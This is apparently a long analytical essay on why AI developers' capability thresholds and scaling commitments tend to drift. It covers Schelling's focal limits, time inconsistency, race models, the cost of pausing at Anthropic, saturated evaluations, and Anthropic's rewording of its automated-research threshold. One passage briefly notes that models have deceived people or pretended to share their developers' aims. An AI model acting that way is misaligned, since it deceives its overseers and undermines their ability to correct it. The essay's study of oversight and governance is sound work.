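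*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that limits in war have to be "qualitative and discrete" to survive. Schelling proposed an experiment in which several people, without consulting each other, write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that people who chose a simple, obvious limit, such as no use at all, would match many others, and that anyone who specified a size of bomb or a type of target would match almost nobody.

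Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a set of extracts from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, includes his best-known illustration. Both sides in the Second World War could follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Likewise, if ten nuclear weapons were acceptable, it would be hard to say why eleven were not. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosives, but everyone would recognise its use as a breach. Schelling expected the first breach to do lasting harm, because the rule would carry much less force in the next war.

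By this standard, "significantly help" is a "some gas" rule. A ban on releasing any model that can take over a defended network without human help would be closer to "no gas". However, Schelling's reasoning mainly concerns enemies who cannot talk to each other and have to guess where the other side will stop. He wrote that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A company writing its own framework has both, so it can write down an inconspicuous line and try to hold it by other means.

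### Arbitrary lines that people keep

Societies often draw sharp lines across gradual changes, and speed limits are only one example. People mature gradually, yet a state can set the age of adulthood at eighteen and keep it there for decades. It is fair to ask why a company cannot do the same with a test score. This is the most serious objection to premise 2, because it holds even if all the steps look alike.

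Lawmakers do not always set exact limits. Asgeirsson discusses an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". No single day of delay seems to make the difference, so wherever a court draws the line, it must treat two nearly identical defendants differently. A fixed number of days would remove the doubt, but Endicott points out that a precise limit can also be arbitrary when it departs from the law's purpose.

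Where societies do accept that drawback, the line usually holds under four conditions. Someone other than the person it restricts enforces it. Anyone can easily tell exactly when it has been crossed. It applies to so many cases that having a settled rule matters more than deciding each one correctly. Nobody has much to gain from arguing over a single case.

| Condition | Speed limit | Age of majority | Capability threshold |
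|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcer | Police and courts | Courts, banks, election officials | Usually none, since the company makes the finding |
| Cheap, exact measurement | Radar | Birth certificate | No |
| Repeated application | Millions of journeys | Everyone, once | Many tests, few findings |
| Little to gain from arguing one case | A modest fine | A wait that ends by itself | Possibly the earnings of a whole model |

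Even speed limits weaken where enforcement is loose. Tenenbaum and Raffman mention a driver who speeds slightly to avoid being late for a meeting, which seems reasonable on any one day. If the police regularly overlook a small excess, drivers come to treat the tolerated speed as the real limit. The age of majority is easier to maintain because nobody can be mistaken for long about a date of birth, and a seventeen-year-old who wants to vote only has to wait.

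Company thresholds fail most of these conditions. Publishing a framework lets outsiders complain about a breach, but complaints are weak enforcement. It is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic has described its own results for biological weapons as falling in a "zone of ambiguity". A threshold based on training compute would meet the measurement condition, as did the 40-bit limit on encryption keys that the United States once used in its export rules. But a compute threshold has the same drawback that Endicott saw in a fixed number of days.

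The third condition is partly met, since companies test every major model. But they find that a model has reached a threshold much less often, and each finding concerns the company's newest and most valuable product. Few routine cases exist as precedents, so it is easy to argue that the latest model is a special case. Thresholds differ most from traffic law on the fourth condition. Contesting a speeding ticket can cost more than the fine, while a company that wins an argument about a threshold may save a product launch.

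One line has held without most of these conditions. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no authority stands above the great powers, the occasions for use have been few and the stakes have been enormous. The line has held partly because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and any country considering one has to expect retaliation. AI companies might hope to deter each other in a similar way, and competitor clauses do resemble the conditional restraint that kept gas out of the Second World War, when each side held back as long as the other did. But a country that used gas first would have had gas used against it, whereas a developer that abandons its safeguards first loses little more than some of its lead when its rivals abandon theirs. Competitor clauses are therefore better at releasing other companies from their promises than at deterring the first company from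 breaking its own.

### Judging the next step by an older plan

Much of the trouble comes from comparing each step only with the one before it, so an obvious remedy is to compare it with an earlier point. White proposes that the self-torturer may advance only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. This improves on Quinn's answer, which cannot explain what is wrong with a man who never made a plan, expected to stop in time, and ended up at setting 1000.

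To find the limit, White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man compares settings far enough apart that he can tell the difference, such as 0, 50 and 100. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting in that series, but finds 350 clearly worse than one of them, he should go no further than 300. A company could similarly compare a new model with one from two or three years earlier.

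Some people who worry about drift in AI policy have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. A company would ask what it would have promised several years ago and act as though it had made that promise. In 2020, for example, a cautious developer might have agreed to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so under this proposal the company should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the company has put them in place.

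People can easily tailor an imagined promise because they already know what happened next. They also set early limits in the wrong place. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. GPT-2 was far weaker than any leading model today. White's rule allows for such mistakes by applying only if the person could foresee the circumstances well enough to plan for them and nothing relevant has since changed in a way they could not reasonably have expected.

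These conditions make the proposal a useful test for drift, even for someone who would not let an imaginary promise decide whether to pause. The company has to say what it has learned since the earlier date that justifies going further. Evidence that a feared capability turned out harmless, or that a new safeguard works, would be a good answer. Saying that the new model is only slightly better than the last, or that rivals are close behind, would not be enough, because anyone writing a threshold in 2023 could have expected both. The test is also fairer when it uses a real document, such as the first RSP or the first Preparedness Framework, because nobody can adjust the wording of a promise already published.

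## What each gain earns and what stopping costs

A company that has chosen a sensible place to stop, and knows exactly when it gets there, may still prefer to continue because stopping has become expensive by then. Under premise 3, each step brings reward and stopping brings loss. Economists have long studied how such incentives can undo a sincere promise. Outsiders have been able to estimate these rewards and losses for one developer, Anthropic, since October 2026, when it opened its accounts to investors before listing on the stock market.

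### Promises that become expensive

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott studied plans that a government has good reason to make and, later, good reason to abandon, a problem economists call time inconsistency. One of their examples is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will do the work. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it. The government's incentive has changed because the inventors have already done the work, even though its goals and information are the same.

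A threshold commitment can follow the same pattern. It helps the company from the start by attracting cautious researchers, reassuring customers and giving lawmakers less reason to step in. The burden comes later, when a model reaches the threshold and the company has already had much of the benefit. Stopping also costs more as the company grows. Giving up one quarter's sales would have cost Anthropic $787 million in the spring of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and $17 billion in the summer of 2026, based on the revenue from the company's filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

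The self-torturer's preferences ran in a circle. A time-inconsistent planner can rank the options at any moment, but the ranking changes once other people have acted on the promise, so looking at the whole series of steps, which might have saved the self-torturer, doesn't help. Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow and difficult to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. Anthropic revises its RSP far more often than every two years. The main protection for a promise that a company can amend so easily is the company's need for people to believe its next one.

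### Racing against other developers

A developer that stops loses more if its rivals keep going. The standard model of this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

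A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up holds back only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

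If the teams care only about winning (*e* = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, and that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The finding about shared information is awkward for frameworks that rely on companies publishing their test results.

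This model has only one prize, but AI companies sell a series of products. A later model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, is closer to their situation. Two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and both face the same risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever only when that risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, the opposite of what the older model would suggest. This is probably because firms that interact repeatedly can hold each other to an agreement only if each can see what the other is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to make developers secretive.

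*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect a developer's decision to race if the developer expects to suffer equally whether it or its rival causes it. This result depends on the developer believing that its restraint would not slow the rival down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that belief in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. They also argue that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize, and conclude that racing is not in the racer's own interest.

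Anthropic's leaders have sided with the pessimists on this point. When the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In June the company called for a pause, on condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop on the same terms.

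There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choosing between safe and unsafe development copied their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game is only a limited guide to how executives behave. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra even though it was well behind Anthropic in revenue.

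### A case with no rivals and perfect tests

Even a company with no competitors has reason to go further than the public would like. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, competition with rivals, and the harm that falls on other people. The last is enough by itself. In an invented example, each new model earns a firm $1 billion and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the firm $500 billion and society $10 trillion. The firm profits from each model because its expected loss is only $500 million, but society's expected loss is $10 billion.

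| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one step | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss from one step (0.1% of that) | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Net result of one step | +$0.5 billion | −$9 billion |

Each step leaves the firm better off, so it always continues. Better tests would not change its decision, because the example already assumes the firm knows the risk exactly. After 50 steps, the firm has earned $50 billion, and the added chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The expected loss to society is close to $490 billion.

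The right-hand column undercounts the benefits, since people usually value what they buy at more than its price. But to justify a step, the total benefit would have to be ten times what the firm earns.

The left-hand column depends heavily on the $500 billion the firm stands to lose. The firm continues only while its gain exceeds the added risk multiplied by that loss, so it would stop if it had more than $1 trillion at stake. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. A company worth that much would earn $1 billion from each step in the example but face expected losses of $1.5 billion, so a very valuable company can have selfish reasons to be careful.

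But a more valuable company probably also gains more from each model, so what matters is the gain as a proportion of the company's value. A firm that considers only its own value will accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk of ruin for any model that raises that value by more than 0.1 percent. A 0.1 percent gain is small by stock market standards. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, a 34 percent rise that briefly took the company's value above $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

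Insurance is a common way to make a firm pay in advance for the harm it may cause others, since riskier firms pay higher premiums. But Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company and its risks to investors, warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the prospectus for including little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors, but the omitted risks are the same ones that the firm in the example ignores.

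Rivals would strengthen the firm's case for continuing, because it could then make the marginal risk argument as well.

### What six weeks would cost

A company can keep selling its older models during a pause, so the main loss is delayed growth. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss from a delay of six weeks, the length of a training pause the company announced in November 2026.

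Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 percent, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. At the same rate, the fourth quarter would bring in about $25 billion. If the whole growth path slipped by six weeks (6/13 of a quarter), fourth-quarter revenue would instead be $25 billion divided by 1.47^(6/13), or about $21 billion. The delay would cost roughly $4 billion, or 16 percent of that quarter's revenue.

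This is an upper bound, because some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models and from extra computing capacity to serve them. Growth is also slowing. It was 144 percent in the second quarter, and if it fell to 25 percent in the fourth, the same delay would cost about $2 billion. But the estimate leaves out customers who would move to a rival during the delay and stay there. It also covers only one quarter, and a company that stayed six weeks behind its old path would keep losing revenue for as long as it kept growing.

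Much of the lost revenue would reduce profit directly, because Anthropic would still be paying for most of its computers. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but its profit margin was 15 percent before stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme. At that margin, a $25 billion quarter would yield $3.75 billion in profit, and losing $4 billion in sales would eliminate it if costs stayed the same.

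A short pause at a threshold looks expensive next to one quarter's profit, but $4 billion is less than 0.3 percent of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. By the reasoning of the invented case, the delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of ruin by 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic could also afford it. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate.

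A long pause would be harder for Anthropic to afford because it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. Anthropic can pay these bills only if it grows several times larger. OpenAI is even less able to afford a long pause. It took in nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and it made its computing deals on the assumption that it will one day earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

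These contracts are firmer commitments than the frameworks. A cloud provider can sue a customer that stops paying, but nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable claim if the company weakens its RSP.

### What Anthropic has told investors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Its directors can therefore turn down profitable business for the sake of safety, but they have no duty to do so in any particular case. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

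Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to dictate the company's decisions. The seven founders hold a class of shares that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates a fourth, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. So the people who would decide whether to pause have more freedom than most chief executives and less to gain personally from continuing. But they still need investors and lenders to pay for the next round of computers.

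In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards might slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

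Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. At the automated-research threshold, the dangerous capability is therefore also the commercial goal, because Anthropic badly wants an AI that can do its researchers' work. By contrast, the company makes no money from a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, so it can block that ability and sell the rest of the model.

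### Caution that pays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, the other companies almost always take an interest in it. Customers and journalists sometimes prompt the same interest.

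Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is real and that Anthropic's strategy of staying in the lead involves a tension. Leading gives a company more influence over the others, but it also speeds up the whole field. According to the essay, Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points", though this claim comes from an interested party and the essay gives no figures.

Amodei's argument works best for practices that a rival can copy without falling behind, such as publishing risk reports or testing models more thoroughly. A long halt is different because the company loses some of its lead each month, and that lead is why rivals would follow its example. If he is right, competition for staff and customers should improve the safeguards in the "then" part of a commitment, but it gives a company much less reason to stop when those safeguards aren't ready.

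Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that a company can refuse business and still prosper. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when it overtook OpenAI's. These figures don't show whether customers liked the refusal or simply wanted the models, and the prospectus warns that the dispute could drive customers away.

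Anthropic has also kept strong models from most of its customers. Restricting Mythos Preview must have cost it some sales, but it made that decision in the quarter when its revenue more than doubled, so it was not choosing between caution and growth.

Model 2 is a weaker case. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, this internal model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release, so it may have given up no revenue. Its staff also use the model heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic therefore gets some of the benefit of a stronger model while appearing to the public only to hold back.

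### Steady income or a few big releases

Anthropic's revenue has grown much less evenly than its models have improved, whereas Premise 3 describes a reward at every step. Mowshowitz thinks revenue growth slowed in the third quarter largely because Anthropic's models were weaker relative to the competition. Users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Complaints about data retention and the time of year may also have contributed. If this is right, customers pay mainly for the best model available, and a company that improves its model slightly while its rivals do the same may earn very little from it, or may even have to charge less. Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and to price cuts that came with new models.

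A developer should therefore be able to skip some steps without losing much revenue, but those are seldom the steps that might cross a capability threshold. A model that is clearly better than its rivals earns the most and is also the most likely to have a capability that no earlier model had, so stopping costs the most when the commitment requires it.

Large releases make a threshold easier to enforce because a launch has a date, executives have to approve it, and outsiders can ask what the tests found. Internal use has no comparable decision point. Engineers can start working with a new model as soon as it is good enough to help, and each improvement makes their own work a little faster. For automated research in particular, the reward may therefore arrive steadily, starting months before there is any product to hold back.

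## How anyone can tell that a threshold has been crossed

A model that engineers already use inside a company can reach a threshold without a launch or any other event that an outsider would notice. Someone has to measure whether it has, and according to premise 4, measurement cannot settle the question. Events since 2025 largely support this premise for the thresholds that companies have come closest to, but the doubt has had opposite effects. It led companies to add safeguards against biological weapons early, whereas on automated research, Anthropic made no finding for almost four months after its own best estimate came out just below the threshold.

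### What a test can rule out

If a model fails a test that is easier than the dangerous activity, such as a biology quiz, that can rule out the dangerous capability, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. Passing does little to show that the model has crossed the threshold, because that takes a test close to the dangerous activity itself. Such tests are slow and expensive to run and may be illegal.

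Early models failed the easy tests, so companies could rule out the worst capabilities with little effort, but newer models pass these tests. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Once every new model passes, companies can't use the test to rule out a dangerous capability, and it is no better than before at showing that a model has one. A company may then know less about how dangerous its newest model is than it knew about a weaker one two years earlier.

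Anthropic changed its rules in October 2024 partly to cope with this. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company replaced tests its board had approved in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to keep up, and a fixed test might miss a new risk or raise an alarm too early. The company also dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how wide the margin should be. Requiring an affirmative case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so when a test is saturated, the company can no longer make its case and has to act.

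Saturation also makes outside evaluators more dependent on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

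### How long a doubtful test stays doubtful

The uncertainty in a capability test can be expressed as months of AI progress. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every 105 days, a pace between METR's two recent estimates of 89 and 131 days, the range covers about nine months of progress.

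Suppose a company had set a threshold at a time horizon of 20 hours, and its tests were always this imprecise. It could no longer rule out a crossing once its best estimate reached about 6 hours, because the top of the range would then reach 20 hours, and it could not show a crossing until its best estimate reached about 38 hours, when the bottom of the range would pass 20. The nine months fall between those two points. The company would be in doubt for eight months at the faster of METR's two rates and for nearly twelve at the slower.

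A rule can require safeguards as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, or only once the crossing is proven. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model set a record on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks, so five or six record-setting models could come out between those two points. For a company that wants to keep selling, the choice of rule may matter more than where the threshold is.

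Better tests would shorten the delay. To cut it to three months at the same pace of progress, METR would need a range whose top was only about 1.8 times its bottom, such as 12 to 22 hours. That would take many more long tasks, and METR has to pay skilled people to work through each one. Testing the next model on the same few long tasks would help less than it seems to, because any error caused by the choice of tasks would carry over.

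The calculation is only an illustration, since no company has set its threshold in hours. With a real threshold, it would also be uncertain how a test score relates to the danger. But the doubt would end sooner if capability jumped well past the threshold in one release.

### Acting on a doubt about biological weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had clearly approached some capability thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

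For a more realistic test, Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If time horizons double every 105 days, the newest models at the end of a six-month trial would have a time horizon more than three times as long as that of the model tested.

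Slow trials can confirm that a company crossed its threshold some time ago, but they are poor at ruling out that the model it wants to release now has crossed it. If a trial shows that an old model helps amateurs substantially, the company's newer models probably do too, unless something blocks that help. A reassuring result goes out of date much faster because it applies only to models no stronger than the one tested.

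Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Later that month, the company applied its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards include filters that check questions and answers for weapons content, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic still distinguished between the two models it released together, leaving the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older protections.

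OpenAI took the same approach. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for the hacking abilities of its programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In its August 2026 statement about Astra, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the higher "Critical" level.

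These decisions are the best evidence against the conclusion that companies will continue whenever there is doubt. Premise 4 was true in each case, yet the companies added safeguards before there was proof that a threshold had been crossed. But they could add these safeguards and still release the model. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, and warned that this might not be true at higher levels.

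Precaution also had a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act. But a company that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger has much less evidence to show them than one that can demonstrate the danger, and Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

Switching on a safeguard early also doesn't guarantee that it works. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed, and raised its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons accordingly.

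### The February finding and a survey of sixteen people

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. It revised both in its February 2026 policy, which also removed the pause commitment. The new text described an AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

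Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new policy to Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic judged that the model could do long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was "far from" fully automating research. It called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". It also said it hoped to develop new assessment methods, especially as the existing ones became saturated.

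As its task-based tests became less useful, Anthropic relied on an internal survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. METR, which had seen additional private material, reviewed this part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

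Even if 15 randomly chosen staff members all answered "no" to a question, up to 18 percent of the whole staff could still answer "yes", at 95 percent confidence. The people who see the most automation may well be a minority of that size. Asking more people would narrow the range but would not show whether their answers were right.

METR's broader criticism was that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could do the whole job. By November, that possibility was the relevant one. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* after learning what corrections Anthropic planned, and still did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

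METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in an important field and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic's answer was therefore probably right in February. But Anthropic had not made a strong affirmative case for it, and METR, an outside evaluator, had to supply better evidence after the model was on sale.

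Outsiders had made similar complaints about Anthropic's earlier evidence. On the forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous poster called wunan drew attention to a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, in which Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. The median heavy user at the company had reported that AI doubled their output. Some commenters thought such evidence did very little to rule out an imminent acceleration, while others disbelieved the figures because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

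### Two rewordings

The February wording was ambiguous, and readers asked whether it required the pace of AI progress to double or only the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. It called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance on its page of policy updates, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the threshold better match its original intent.

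These two readings are far apart, as Anthropic's example shows. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

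Speeding up researchers threefold would not triple research output, because they also need computers for their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple model that treats researchers' labour and experimental computing as equally important. If computing stays the same, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty in this first step and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her rough estimate to ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

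Under the productivity reading, Anthropic might have met the threshold before the summer. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used this figure in several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The result depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before, and others at METR disagreed with it. Cotra estimates, though, that even a fivefold increase in researchers' output might not double the pace of progress.

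Anthropic reworded the threshold again on 8 July. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but something else keeps overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improvements lead to ever faster AI improvements, and steady progress might not lead to that. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

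The effect of the changes is easiest to see in three invented cases:

| Case | February wording | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' productivity, and overall progress is 30% faster | Arguable | Not met | Not met |
| Progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace | Arguable | Arguable | Not met |
| Overall progress doubles, probably because of AI, and looks likely to accelerate further | Met | Met | Met |

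Under the July text, Anthropic still meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers. It also meets the threshold if three conditions hold together. First, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, it must be likely that progress will speed up even more if the trend continues.

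Each rewording ruled out a reading under which the company would have met the threshold sooner. Both were reasonable, because a threshold meant to detect runaway progress should not be met simply by programmers getting busier. But Anthropic made these changes when its pace was already approaching the threshold, and its next risk report covered its models up to a date only a week after the July version took effect.

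The new wording also moved the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic needed an affirmative case that a model was far from a threshold. Now the threshold counts as met "if we determine" that it is. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have the final say on the company's risk assessments, so if they are in doubt, the threshold does not count as met.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

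Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. In the public version of the report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February.

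The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

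In its assessment of this section, published on 5 November, METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5 percent gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible measurement error, and it could decide whether the threshold had been crossed only because the threshold was a round number.

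In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that they had not.

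Those researchers had a reasonable case. Anthropic was fairly confident that things other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, although it believed that its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress at the faster pace. Its central estimate was just below two, and it suspected that even this was too high, so the estimate does not show that the threshold had been crossed. Under the standard that Anthropic applied to biological weapons in May 2025, however, the safeguards would have been triggered, because the company could not make a strong argument that it was below the threshold.

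### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

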